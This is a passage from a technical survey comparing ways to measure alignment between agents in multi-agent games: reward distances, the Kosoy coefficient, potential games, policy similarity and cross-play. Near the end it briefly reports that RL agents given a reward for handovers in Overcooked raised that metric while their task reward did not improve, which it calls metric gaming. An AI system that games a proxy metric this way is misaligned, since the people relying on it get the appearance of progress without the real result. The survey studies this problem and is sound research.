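EPIC is also less reliable when observers see only some of the possible transitions. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) give the example of a ten-by-ten grid, where EPIC averages over at least 10,000 transitions, from every cell to every cell, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. In another example, with eight states, they applied random shaping to a constant reward 1,000 times. EPIC should have produced the same transformed reward every time, and with complete data it did. The standard deviation of the results rose to 2.84 when 33% of the transitions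 were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

Nyanhongo and colleagues therefore propose the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, which adds four averages to the transformation. They choose the states in these averages to cancel any leftover shaping, as far as possible using only transitions that are likely to be in the data. If $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ the largest unshaped reward, they bound the remaining error, relative to the largest possible transformed reward, at $M/3Z$, compared with $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/Z$ for EPIC. The proof assumes that the data include nearly all the transitions that follow the environment's dynamics.

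They then used each distance to recognise agents by their rewards. A classifier received a reward computed from some of an agent's behaviour and assigned it to the agent whose known rewards were closest. In the combat game StarCraft II, with game scores as rewards, it was right 76.5% of the time with the new distance, 69.5% with DARD, 67.4% with EPIC and 65.5% with a plain Pearson distance. With inferred rewards, the advantage was smaller and DARD was sometimes better. The experiment shows that the distances capture something characteristic of each agent, but not necessarily its goals, because two agents with the same goal and different habits would also have distinguishable inferred rewards.

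Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC, the distance with the best guarantees, out of these tests because of the computation it requires. Calculating it involves the value of a reference policy, and in large environments estimating that value can take about as much computation as training an agent, which reward distances were supposed to make unnecessary. This makes STARC the hardest of the distances to use in complex games.

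An alternative is to ask for rankings and skip the rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to check whether a proposed reward function agrees with a person's preferences. The person ranks several trajectories, which are complete courses of events, or gambles between them. The reward function ranks the same items by expected return. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

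$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ and $Y_0$ count the pairs tied in only one of the rankings. The result runs from −1 to 1.

In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person who would rather stay parked disagrees with the reward function about one of the six pairs that these four options form, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Potential shaping doesn't change the coefficient if all the options share the same distribution of starting states. In a study of 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, participants picked reward functions that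 led to good policies 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient.

The formula needs only two rankings, so it can also compare two reward functions, or two people who have never written one down. It gives −0.67 for the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma, because the players agree only that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. The dominated-conflict game also scores −0.67, although one of its conflicts is over a difference of 13 and its only agreement is over a difference of 1. Rankings of outcomes do not show how much is at stake. Asking the players to also rank gambles recovers some of that information, but whoever chooses the gambles then decides how heavily each disagreement counts.

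## Value-based measures: what one agent's behaviour is worth to another

Distances and rankings compare what two agents want, but a cooperator and a defector in the prisoner's dilemma can have symmetric payoffs and still treat each other very differently. Kosoy's answer to Turner's question on LessWrong measures this treatment using the policies the agents follow. It compares agent A's expected payoff with the best and worst payoffs for A that agent B could have brought about.

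### The Kosoy coefficient

Write $U_A(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ for A's expected payoff when A follows policy $\pi_A$ and B follows $\pi_B$. Hold A's policy fixed and let $\pi'_B$ range over everything B could have done instead. The coefficient for what B does for A is then

$$K_{B\to A} = \frac{U_A(\pi_A,\pi_B) - \min_{\pi'_B} U_A(\pi_A,\pi'_B)}{\max_{\pi'_B} U_A(\pi_A,\pi'_B) - \min_{\pi'_B} U_A(\pi_A,\pi'_B)}$$

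The score is 0 if B's policy is the worst available for A and 1 if it is the best. Shifting or rescaling A's payoffs doesn't change the score, and the formula doesn't use B's payoffs. To score what A does for B, we swap the two players.

| Game | Row's and Column's play | Column's service to Row | Row's service to Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | 0 | 0 |
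| Prisoner's dilemma | Row cooperates, Column defects | 0 | 1 |
| Pure coordination | Both choose Left | 1 | 1 |
| Pure coordination | Row chooses Left, Column Right | 0 | 0 |
| Dominated conflict | Top and Right | 1 | 0 |
| Traveller's dilemma | Both claim 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Traveller's dilemma | Both claim 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching pennies | Both toss a fair coin | undefined | undefined |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the coefficient for a player who cooperates with probability $p$ is $p$, whatever the other player does. It is therefore 1 for Turner's cooperator and 0 for the defector, while reward correlation was −0.69 for both.

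In the dominated-conflict game, Column's behaviour towards Row and Row's behaviour towards Column get different scores, even though both players receive 2. Given that Row chooses Top, Column can give Row either 1 or 2, and gives 2. Given that Column chooses Right, Row can give Column either 2 or 11, and gives 2.

In the traveller's dilemma, the coefficient, unlike correlation, falls as claims move towards the equilibrium. If A claims 100 dollars, A can get anything from 0 to 100, depending on B's claim. If B undercuts by claiming 99, A gets 97, so the coefficient is 0.97. If A claims 10 and B claims 9, A gets 7 out of a possible 12, and the coefficient is 0.58. If A claims 3 and B claims 2, A gets nothing, and the coefficient is 0.

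The mismatched players in pure coordination also score 0, although their payoffs are identical. Each failed to guess the other's choice, which gave both the lowest possible payoff. So the coefficient, like the outcome scores, does not separate goals from competence.

When both players in matching pennies toss fair coins, neither can affect the other's expected payoff, so the formula divides 0 by 0. Turner suggested setting the coefficient to 1 here, but Kosoy preferred to leave it undefined because Column could equally be described as perfectly aligned or perfectly misaligned. If Row instead shows heads 51% of the time, Column can give Row an expected payoff of 0.02 or −0.02. Column then scores 1 if it loses on purpose and 0 if it plays to win, even though its choice changes Row's expected payoff by only 0.04. This supports Kosoy's choice, since no single value for the fair-coin case would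 fit both scores.

### Grading an outcome or grading an agent

In *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, Turner interpreted the coefficient as the extent to which B chooses a best response on A's behalf, and saw it as an advantage that the formula doesn't use B's payoffs.

Another participant thought Kosoy had correctly answered a different question from Turner's. Turner had asked about the incentives in a game, or perhaps about particular agents playing it, but the coefficient grades a single outcome. The participant argued that alignment is a property of agents and incentives, while an outcome is just favourable or unfavourable. When people call an AI system aligned with their values, they mean that it would tend to act in ways that suit them across a wide range of situations, which a high score in one game does not establish. One could treat everything the system ever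 does as a single game, with its entire program as its policy. But then a high coefficient would only restate the original goal, that the system's behaviour should have high expected value for people.

This last step goes a little too far, because the coefficient adds a baseline that expected value lacks. A doctor whose patient has an incurable disease may achieve little and still have done the best that anyone could. But the main objection is sound, and Column's perfect score of 1 in the dominated-conflict game illustrates it. Column chooses Right because Right always gives it a payoff 1 higher than Left does. It would choose Right even if Row had chosen Bottom, where Right would lower Row's payoff by 1. The score is therefore no evidence that Column cares about Row.

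### Assuming that B plays for itself

Kosoy also suggests bringing B's payoffs back in by requiring B's policy to be a best response to A's. The coefficient then describes how B's incentives lead it to treat A. The participant who objected to the original version noted that this gives the right extremes. Whatever A does, a payoff-maximising B scores 1 in a common-payoff game and 0 in a constant-sum game, provided B can affect A's payoff.

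The repair works less well between the extremes. B always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, so the game scores 0, the same as a constant-sum game. Only the direction of B's incentive matters, not its strength. If we lower the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 3.01, B still does slightly better by defecting against a cooperator and still scores 0. If we lower it to 2.99, B cooperates with a cooperator and scores 1, so a change of 0.02 in B's payoffs moves the coefficient from one end of the scale to the other. In any game where B has only two actions, the repaired coefficient is 0 or 1 unless B is indifferent or powerless.

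It also still depends on A's policy. Column's best response in the dominated-conflict game is always Right, which scores 1 if Row is more likely to choose Top and 0 if Row is more likely to choose Bottom. Requiring both players' policies to form a Nash equilibrium would rule out the second case, since Row has no good reason to choose Bottom, but in matching pennies the coefficient is undefined at the only equilibrium.

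Kosoy's remedy is to let B choose after seeing A's strategy. If Column can see which side of the coin Row has shown, Column picks the other side and wins every time, and the coefficient is 0. If Column learns only that Row will toss a fair coin, the coefficient is still undefined. The remedy therefore works only if Column sees Row's choice, which the original game doesn't allow and which lowers Row's expected payoff from 0 to −1.

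### What it would cost B to do better

The Kosoy coefficient can be 0 whether B would have to sacrifice a lot or a little to help. In the dominated-conflict game, Row could raise Column's payoff by 9 by moving to Bottom, but would lose 13. When both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, either could raise the other's payoff by 4, but would lose 1. The coefficient is 0 in both cases, yet withholding help seems much more reasonable in the first.

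Another participant in Turner's thread proposed grading players by how much of their own payoff they will give up per unit gained by the other player. A player at 0 helps the other only when doing so doesn't reduce its own payoff. A player at 1 accepts any loss that produces a larger gain for the other, and so maximises the total payoff. Higher values mean putting the other player first. Row's choice of Top is compatible with any value up to 13/9 (about 1.4), so a player who cared equally about both payoffs would also choose Top. Mutual defection is compatible only with values up to 1/4. This measure fits the intuitive difference between the two games better than the Kosoy coefficient does, but it requires a common unit for the players' payoffs, which scale independence rules out.

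Economists had a relative of Kosoy's formula almost thirty years earlier. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, studied players who want to be kind to those who are kind to them, and therefore needed a measure of kindness. Rabin's function compares the payoff that player 1 gives player 2 with an "equitable" payoff:

$$\text{kindness} = \frac{\text{payoff given} - \text{equitable payoff}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}$$

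The equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs that player 1 could give player 2, leaving out options that are worse for both players than some alternative. Lecture slides from Columbia University give an example in which player 1 has four actions, with payoffs to players 1 and 2 of (3, 9), (4, 5), (7, 1) and (−1, −1). The last action is worse for both players than any of the others, so it is left out, and the equitable payoff is the average of 9 and 1, or 5. The four actions have kindness scores of 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.6, and Kosoy coefficients of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The two formulas have the same denominator, so the scores always differ by a constant once player 2's action is fixed. Rabin's scale can distinguish generosity from harm because its zero is a neutral point, while the corresponding value on Kosoy's scale, 0.6 in this example, has no such interpretation.

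Rabin also computes kindness from what player 1 believes player 2 will do. That suggests a way to separate goals from bad luck. If two friends go to different cafés, each expecting the other to be there, their Kosoy coefficient is 0 when we calculate it from what they did, but 1 when we calculate it from what they expected. But an observer who can see where people go usually can't see what they expected.

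### Longer games

To apply the coefficient to a Markov game, we replace each expected payoff $U_A$ in the formula with $V_A$, A's value from the starting state. This avoids the timing problem with step-by-step correlation, because a value includes later rewards.

Finding the two ends of the scale means solving two single-agent problems with A's policy held fixed. One agent takes B's place and learns to maximise A's return, and another learns to minimise it. Both problems can be solved exactly in a small game, but in a large one each requires a full training run. A group of five agents has 20 ordered pairs, which means training 40 extra agents. If one of the original agents then changes its policy, 32 of the 40 are out of date, because they learned to play alongside the old policy.

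Imperfect training also distorts the score. Suppose the best possible helper would bring A's return to 100 and the worst adversary would bring it to 0. If B brings it to 90, B should score 0.9. But if the helper we train only brings it to 80, B scores 1.13, above the intended maximum of 1. An adversary that fails to find the most damaging policy raises the bottom of the scale, which makes B look worse than it is.

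*ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing how well agents cooperate with partners they have never trained with, uses a measure related to the upper end of Kosoy's scale. Its Best Response Proximity compares an agent's performance with each partner to that of an approximate best response to that partner, then takes the mean or median over partners. When the reward is shared, a best response to a partner is also the best possible help for that partner. *ZSC-Eval* introduces the measure because average returns give too much influence to capable partners. If the best possible agent could deliver 4 soups with a clumsy cook and 20 with a skilled one, delivering 3 with the clumsy cook (75% of the best possible) is a better performance than delivering 10 with the skilled one (50%). It also recommends reporting the spread across partners.

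The partner's policy affects an agent's incentives as well as the difficulty of the task. Suppose two agents repeat the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.9, and A plays tit for tat. The best B can do for A is to always cooperate, which gives A 30, and the worst is to always defect, which gives A 9. A selfish B gets 30 by always cooperating and 14 by always defecting, so it cooperates and has a coefficient of 1. Now suppose A always cooperates. The same selfish B always defects, A gets 0 out of a possible 30, and B's coefficient is 0, even though B's goals have not changed. The coefficient still accurately describes how B treats A, but B's cooperation in the first case is partly due to A's policy, which made cooperating worthwhile.

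### How small differences in reward add up

When two agents' rewards are known and nearly equal, we can limit the damage one can do to the other without training any helpers or adversaries. Suppose the rewards never differ by more than $k$ at any step. Then, for every joint policy $\pi$, the agents' values can differ by at most

$$|V_A(\pi) - V_B(\pi)| \;\le\; k + \gamma k + \gamma^2 k + \dots = \frac{k}{1-\gamma}$$

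Suppose B, or both agents together, switch from $\pi$ to a joint policy $\pi'$ that is at least as good for B. Applying the inequality once to each policy gives

$$V_A(\pi') \;\ge\; V_B(\pi') - \frac{k}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; V_B(\pi) - \frac{k}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; V_A(\pi) - \frac{2k}{1-\gamma}$$

So a change that helps B can reduce A's return by at most $2k/(1-\gamma)$. With $k = 0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 2 units of reward.

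The limit is reached, for example, when B earns 1 per step on either of two routes, while A earns 1.01 per step if B takes the eastern route and 0.99 if B takes the western one. B's value is 100 either way, but A's drops from 101 to 99 if B switches from east to west.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) contains a proof of this kind for an AI system that can either act on its own or ask a human. The system's reward and the human's each stay within $\kappa$ of a common reward, so they can differ by up to $2\kappa$. If switching from asking to acting in some state doesn't lower the system's value, it lowers the human's by at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, which is the same limit with $k = 2\kappa$.

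Whether 2 units is a small loss depends on what else the agents can earn. It is about 2% of A's value on the two routes. But if the agents' only other reward were 1 for completing a delivery, after which the episode continues, a difference of 0.01 per step, perhaps over battery use, could reduce A's value by twice the delivery reward. The limit also grows quickly as the discount factor approaches 1. At 0.999, the same $k$ allows a loss of 20.

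Like STARC's upper bound, this guarantee covers only changes that leave one of the agents at least as well off. It therefore doesn't rule out the travellers' drop from 100 to 2, which leaves both worse off.

### One function for everyone's gains

A potential game requires a weaker kind of agreement. There is a single function $\Phi$ of the joint actions such that, whenever one player changes its action and the others keep theirs, the change in that player's payoff equals the change in $\Phi$. Every common-payoff game is a potential game, with the shared payoff as $\Phi$. The potential used in potential shaping is a different function, which depends on the state, and Garrido-Merchán notes that people regularly confuse the two.

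*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) calls potential games the archetypal setting of multi-agent coordination, in which the agents' utilities are "perfectly aligned" through the common function $\Phi$. But the prisoner's dilemma is also a potential game. Defecting gains a player 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so we can set $\Phi$ to 0 if both cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both defect.

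| Row's action | Column's action | Potential $\Phi$ | Remainder | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The potential is highest at mutual defection, and players who each improve their own payoff move towards it. The remainder is the part of Row's payoff that depends only on Column's action. It falls by 5 when Column defects, which more than cancels the rise in $\Phi$. A potential excludes this part by design because it doesn't affect what Row should do, whereas the Kosoy coefficient includes it because it accounts for most of Column's effect on Row. So two players can be perfectly aligned in Leonardos and colleagues' sense while each has a Kosoy coefficient of 0.

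Pure coordination is the only other potential game among the five test games. If a game has a potential, the movers' gains must add up to 0 over any loop of single-player moves that returns to its starting point. The gains can add up to 8 around the four cells of matching pennies, because the losing player in each cell gains 2 by switching. They add up to 2 in the dominated-conflict game, which has only an ordinal potential, one that rises whenever the moving player gains but not by the same amount. Ranking games by whether they have an exact potential therefore places a game where selfish play produces the worst possible total above one where it produces the best.

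A Markov potential game satisfies the same condition for values: if one agent changes its policy, its value changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$, from every starting state. A game can fail this condition even if each state is a potential game on its own. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, A receives 2 per step in one state and B receives 2 per step in the other. The players' actions don't affect these rewards, so each state is trivially a potential game. The players stay in the current state if their actions match and move to the other if they differ. A wants to stay in the first state and B wants to leave it, so they are playing matching pennies over the next state.

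In a converse example, the players face a constant-sum game in one state. At the next step, each gets the reward the other just received, scaled up to offset discounting. Both players get the same discounted total over the two steps, so the conflict disappears. With potential games, as with correlation, rewards at a single step can be a poor guide to whether the agents' interests conflict.

The first example also shows that a rule of thumb is missing a condition. Garrido-Merchán says a game is a Markov potential game if the agents share a common reward, or if each agent's reward is a common reward plus a term that depends only on the state and that agent's own action. Leonardos and colleagues' two-state game meets the second condition, with a common reward of 0, but it isn't a Markov potential game. The second condition is sufficient if the agents' actions don't influence which state comes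 next, which is one of the cases that Leonardos and colleagues prove.

These games are attractive in practice because agents can learn in them without coordinating. Leonardos and colleagues proved that if each agent independently adjusts its policy to raise its own value, the agents reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates with exact information and $1/\varepsilon^6$ with sampled experience. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, and different equilibria can have different values. In a two-by-two example from Garrido-Merchán, the potential has one peak where the payoffs are 4 and 4 and a higher one where they are 5 and 4. Greedy learners stop at one or the other depending on where they start. In the prisoner's dilemma the only peak is mutual defection, so the same guarantee means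 that learners reliably end up there.

*Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures how far a game is from having a potential. Guo, Li and colleagues point out that few realistic games have been proved to be Markov potential games, and that it is hard to check whether a given game is one. Their $\alpha$ is the largest mismatch between a change in an agent's value and the change in $\Phi$, using the function $\Phi$ that makes this mismatch as small as possible. Every finite Markov game has an $\alpha$, and any joint policy that maximises this $\Phi$ from every state is within $\alpha$ of a Nash equilibrium. For the one-shot test games, $\alpha$ is 0 in pure coordination and the prisoner's dilemma, 0.5 in the dominated-conflict game and 2 in matching pennies.

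Guo, Li and colleagues prove that $\alpha$ is at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$ if every agent's reward stays within $\kappa$ of a common reward. With $\kappa = 0.005$ and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 100, which is too large to be of much use. The argument about small reward differences gives a much tighter bound. If we take the return from the common reward as $\Phi$, each agent's value stays within $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ of it, so $\alpha$ is at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, or 1. This agrees with their numerical experiment, in which $\alpha$ grew much more slowly with the discount factor than their bound did. Computing $\alpha$ is harder for a game without such a structure, because the calculation has a constraint for each of the infinitely many pairs of policies an agent might switch between.

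## Policy-based measures: comparing what agents do

The value-based measures all require knowing the agents' payoffs. An observer of two chatbots negotiating, or of two strangers in an online game, usually sees only their actions. Some measures therefore compare policies directly, and one of them needs only how each player would rank the available actions.

### Ranking actions

A participant in Turner's thread on LessWrong proposed ranking B's actions twice, once by how good they are for A and once by how good they are for B. Both rankings assume that A sees B's action and then makes its best reply. The more similar the rankings, the better aligned B is with A. The participant didn't specify how to compare the rankings, but Kendall's tau-b, which Muslimani and colleagues used for trajectories, is a natural choice.

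In the prisoner's dilemma, A defects whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 and B gets 0, and if B defects, both get 1. A is therefore better off if B cooperates, while B is better off defecting, so they rank B's actions in opposite orders and the score is −1.

A's alignment score with B can differ from B's score with A. Suppose each picks a number from 1 to 10. A's payoff is the sum of the two numbers, and B's payoff is its own number minus A's. A higher number from B helps both players, so B is perfectly aligned with A. A higher number from A helps A and hurts B, so A is perfectly misaligned with B. The correlation between their payoffs is 0.

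Another participant suggested marking each player's best reply to each of the other's actions, then calculating the share of marked cells that are marked for both players. The table shows the results of applying both ideas to the test games.

| Game | Column's alignment with Row | Row's alignment with Column | Shared best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pure coordination | all actions tied | all actions tied | 1 |
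| Matching pennies | all actions tied | all actions tied | 0 |
| Dominated conflict | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1/99 |

The ranking measure handles the dominated-conflict game well. Row would never reply with Bottom, so the large conflict there doesn't affect Column's score. But because the measure assumes that the other player sees an action before replying, it can't distinguish pure coordination from matching pennies. A player who moves second can always match the other's choice, or avoid matching it, so all of the first player's actions are equally good for both players. The assumption also hides the problem in the traveller's dilemma. If the second traveller sees the first's claim, the first does best to claim 100 and be undercut once, for a payoff of 97. When they claim at the same time, the undercutting continues below 99.

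The shared-best-reply measure has a different weakness. A cell that is a best reply for both players is a Nash equilibrium, so the measure only counts equilibria and can't distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from the dominated-conflict game. Someone in the thread also pointed out a game in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. All their best replies are shared, so the game gets a perfect score even though their interests partly conflict. The measure's proposer conceded that it works better when players take turns.

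Like rankings of outcomes, rankings of actions ignore how much is at stake. A colleague who won't spend a minute to save another a day's work gets the same score as a burglar, −1. Small changes in payoffs can also flip the score. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising B's payoff for being exploited from 0 to 0.99 would leave B's score at −1, but raising it to 1.01 would change the score to 1. But rankings require much less information than payoffs, since people can often say which action they prefer but not by how much.

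The participant who proposed the ranking measure considered replacing B's payoffs with the choices B would make, but decided against it because, in the thought experiment about stealing, the AI would then appear better aligned once the person became as strong as the AI. Measures that start from observed behaviour cannot avoid this risk.

### How alike two agents behave

*System Neural Diversity* (2023) introduced a distance between two agents' policies. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) averages it over all pairs in a team of $n$ agents:

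$$\text{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)\,|O|}\sum_{i<j}\;\sum_{o\in O} W_2\big(\pi_i(o),\,\pi_j(o)\big)$$

Here $O$ is a set of observations, and $\pi_i(o)$ is the probability distribution over agent $i$'s actions when it observes $o$. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If two of three robots always drive at 1 metre per second and the third always drives at 3, the pairwise distances are 0, 2 and 2, and the team's diversity is 1.33. *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and Ai, 2024) instead calculates distances from a learned representation of each agent's decisions, which can be adjusted to compare only certain aspects of behaviour.

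In a complicated game, two players may press different buttons to do the same thing. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (Sharma, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares higher-level choices, using more than 100,000 human games of Bleeding Edge, an Xbox game in which two teams of four fight over power cells. The researchers identified moments when a player could do either of two things, such as attack a nearby enemy or run away, and calculated how likely players were to complete each one soon afterward. They grouped these choices along three axes: fighting or fleeing, exploring or heading straight for an objective, and playing alone or with others.

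To compare people with AI players, Sharma and colleagues trained a neural network on nearly 8,000 hours of human play to predict a player's next controller input. Both people and the AI fled more than they fought, but people varied in how readily they fought, while almost all the AI players behaved alike. People mostly headed straight for objectives, whereas the AI was about as likely to explore. With one commonly analysed character, people spent about 56% of their time alongside allies, while the AI spent about 70% of its time alone. When the researchers mapped players by their fighting and exploring habits, a player's position on the map had no visible relation to its score, so the method detects differences that an outcome score would miss.

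Sharma and colleagues take the results as evidence that the AI is not aligned with humans. The AI's uniformity is weak evidence for this, because its 116 "players" were all runs of a single network, while the 123 people on the map were different individuals. One person playing 116 times would presumably vary less than 123 people do. The AI's preference for playing alone is stronger evidence, but the network was trained only to imitate people, so the preference looks more like imperfect imitation than a different goal.

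### Similar behaviour and shared goals

Two defectors in the prisoner's dilemma have identical policies, but each lowers the other's payoff by 4 by defecting instead of cooperating. In matching pennies, both players toss a fair coin although their interests are exactly opposed. A behavioural distance would be 0 in both cases.

Agents with the same goal may also need to behave differently. In Cleanup, for example, the behavioural distance between Wei and colleagues' cleaner and apple picker would be large, although they had exactly the same reward.

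Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) proved in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* that whether a team of specialists can earn more reward than a uniform team depends on the curvature of the functions that make up the team's reward. Suppose two agents share two tasks, and the score on each task is the highest effort either agent puts into it. If both agents split their effort evenly, they score 0.5 on each task, while two agents who specialise in different tasks score 1 on each. If the agents' efforts are added together instead, both teams score 1 on each task, so specialising brings no benefit.

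A behavioural distance also depends on the situations in which we compare the agents. *System Neural Diversity* points out that comparing policies over all possible continuous observations is intractable, so someone has to choose a sample. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, use the situations that arise with a particular partner. They let policy $\pi_1$ play with a partner $\pi$, record the history $\tau_t$ before each of $\pi_1$'s $n$ decisions, and check whether $\pi_2$ would have made the same decision:

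$$S_\pi(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi_1(\tau_t)=\pi_2(\tau_t)\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the decisions match and 0 if they don't. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat and unconditional cooperation make the same decisions when their partner always cooperates, so their similarity is 1. When their partner always defects, they agree only in the first round, so their similarity over ten rounds is 0.1. Someone who had seen them play only with cooperative partners couldn't tell which one retaliates.

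### Whether one agent's actions make the other's possible

A team of specialists can work well because each member supplies what another needs. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measure this interdependence in Overcooked, the simulated kitchen. They describe each action $a$ by its preconditions, $\text{pre}(a)$, which must be true before an agent can perform it, and by the facts it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$. An earlier action $a_j$ by one agent and a later action $a_i$ by the other are interdependent if

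$$\text{add}(a_j) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i)$$

For example, when one cook puts an onion on the counter, the other can pick it up. This interdependence is constructive if the onion ends up in a soup, as the goal requires, but not if the cooks merely pass it back and forth.

Biswas and colleagues tested four agents, each trained with a different method for cooperating with unfamiliar partners. A cook can make soup alone in the Counter Circuit kitchen, but the Forced Coordination kitchen requires both cooks to work together. The agents played with copies of themselves, a scripted cook, models of human players and 36 human participants. They achieved the following results with their own copies.

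| Agent | Reward, cooperation optional | Constructive interdependence | Reward, cooperation required | Constructive interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 10.23 | 200 | 30.43 |
| MEP | 100 | 1.05 | 140 | 29.5 |
| HSP | 120 | 1.82 | 100 | 22.87 |
| FCP | 60 | 0 | 80 | 16.0 |

COLE and HSP earned the same reward in the first kitchen, but COLE had more than five times as many constructive interdependences. In teams with human participants, reward and constructive interdependence correlated at 0.81 when cooperation was required and only 0.19 when it was optional. The task's design partly explains the higher correlation, because nobody can deliver a soup in Forced Coordination without handing things over.

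People often tried to start a handover. The agents failed to respond to 70% to 98% of these attempts in the optional kitchen, depending on the agent, and to about 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination. HSP and FCP ignored every onion the scripted cook set out for them and earned no reward.

None of this shows that the agents had different goals from their partners, since everyone received the same reward for a delivered soup. Low interdependence is not always a fault either, because two cooks who work separately may do as well as two who cooperate, and they avoid the risk of waiting for help that never comes. But an agent may earn a high score while ignoring its partner's offers of help, and the interdependence measure detects this while the reward does not.

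The definition of constructive interdependence requires a goal. This is no problem when both cooks want soup. If their goals differ, someone has to decide whose goal counts, because one agent's actions can also enable another to harm it, as when an owner leaves a door unlocked and makes a burglary possible.

In preliminary experiments, Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive interdependence during training. The agents' interdependence rose steadily while their task reward stayed about the same. If only delivered soups matter, this fits Kim and colleagues' definition of metric gaming, since the metric improved and welfare didn't. The extra handovers are worthwhile only if they make the agents better partners for people.

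### Changing partners

Partner-change tests ask whether an agent can work with partners it didn't train with. Researchers call play with training partners self-play, and play with separately trained partners cross-play. Suppose that one training run produces a pair of policies $\pi_1 = (\pi_1^1, \pi_1^2)$, one for each role in the game, and another run produces $\pi_2$. If $J$ is the expected shared return, the cross-play score, as Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) define it in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, is

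$$\text{XP}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \tfrac12\Big(J(\pi_1^1,\pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1,\pi_1^2)\Big)$$

The gap between the average self-play and cross-play scores indicates how much the agents rely on habits they share only with their training partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) recommends cross-play as an easy first test. If agents trained by the same method from different random starting points can't work together, they are unlikely to work well with people.

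Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents can develop private codes, for example by using the hint "blue" to tell a partner to play its leftmost card. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports results for three-player Hanabi with agents trained by Other-Play, a method designed to discourage arbitrary codes. Although all the players had the same goal, these agents scored 23.98 out of 25 in self-play but only 17.36 with agents from other training runs and 12.18 with Clone Bot, which imitates human play.

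The gap between self-play and cross-play scores is therefore an unreliable measure of conflict. In pure coordination, one training run may produce two agents that go left, and another may produce two that go right. Each pair gets the full payoff in self-play and nothing in cross-play. Selfish agents in the prisoner's dilemma have conflicting interests, but they defect in every run, so they get 1 each whoever their partner is. Of the five test games, pure coordination is the only one in which equilibrium players can show a gap, and it is also the only one in which their interests are identical.

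When agents share a reward, however, behavioural similarity can predict compatibility well. Yu and colleagues trained 30 Hanabi agents with three methods, paired them in all 900 combinations and had each pair play 10,000 games. Pairs scored higher the more an agent's new partner behaved like its training partner. The correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.874 to 0.905, depending on the training method. The researchers then retrained agents with partners that made a random move 20% of the time. For one method, this raised the average cross-play score from 7.70 to 11.38, although the agents' reward had not changed.

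Similar policies don't help when the task calls for different roles. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) describes a video of two Waymo self-driving cars that met at a narrow passage and each tried to let the other go first. Such caution works well with assertive human drivers, but two cars with the same policy can block each other.

Cross-play may also overestimate compatibility if the agents are too similar. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) warns that agents with the same architecture may retain implicit knowledge about one another, so it also pairs each agent with 40 partners trained with other researchers' standard self-play methods. Wolski and colleagues tested a related concern by varying implementation details of Other-Play, such as the network type and learning-rate schedule. Agents scored 4.89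 on average with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one, so changing only the random seed was a reasonable shortcut. This result covers one game and one training method, and the researchers had already discarded half of their 22 implementations because the agents played too badly even with their own training partners.

### Agents whose rewards nobody knows

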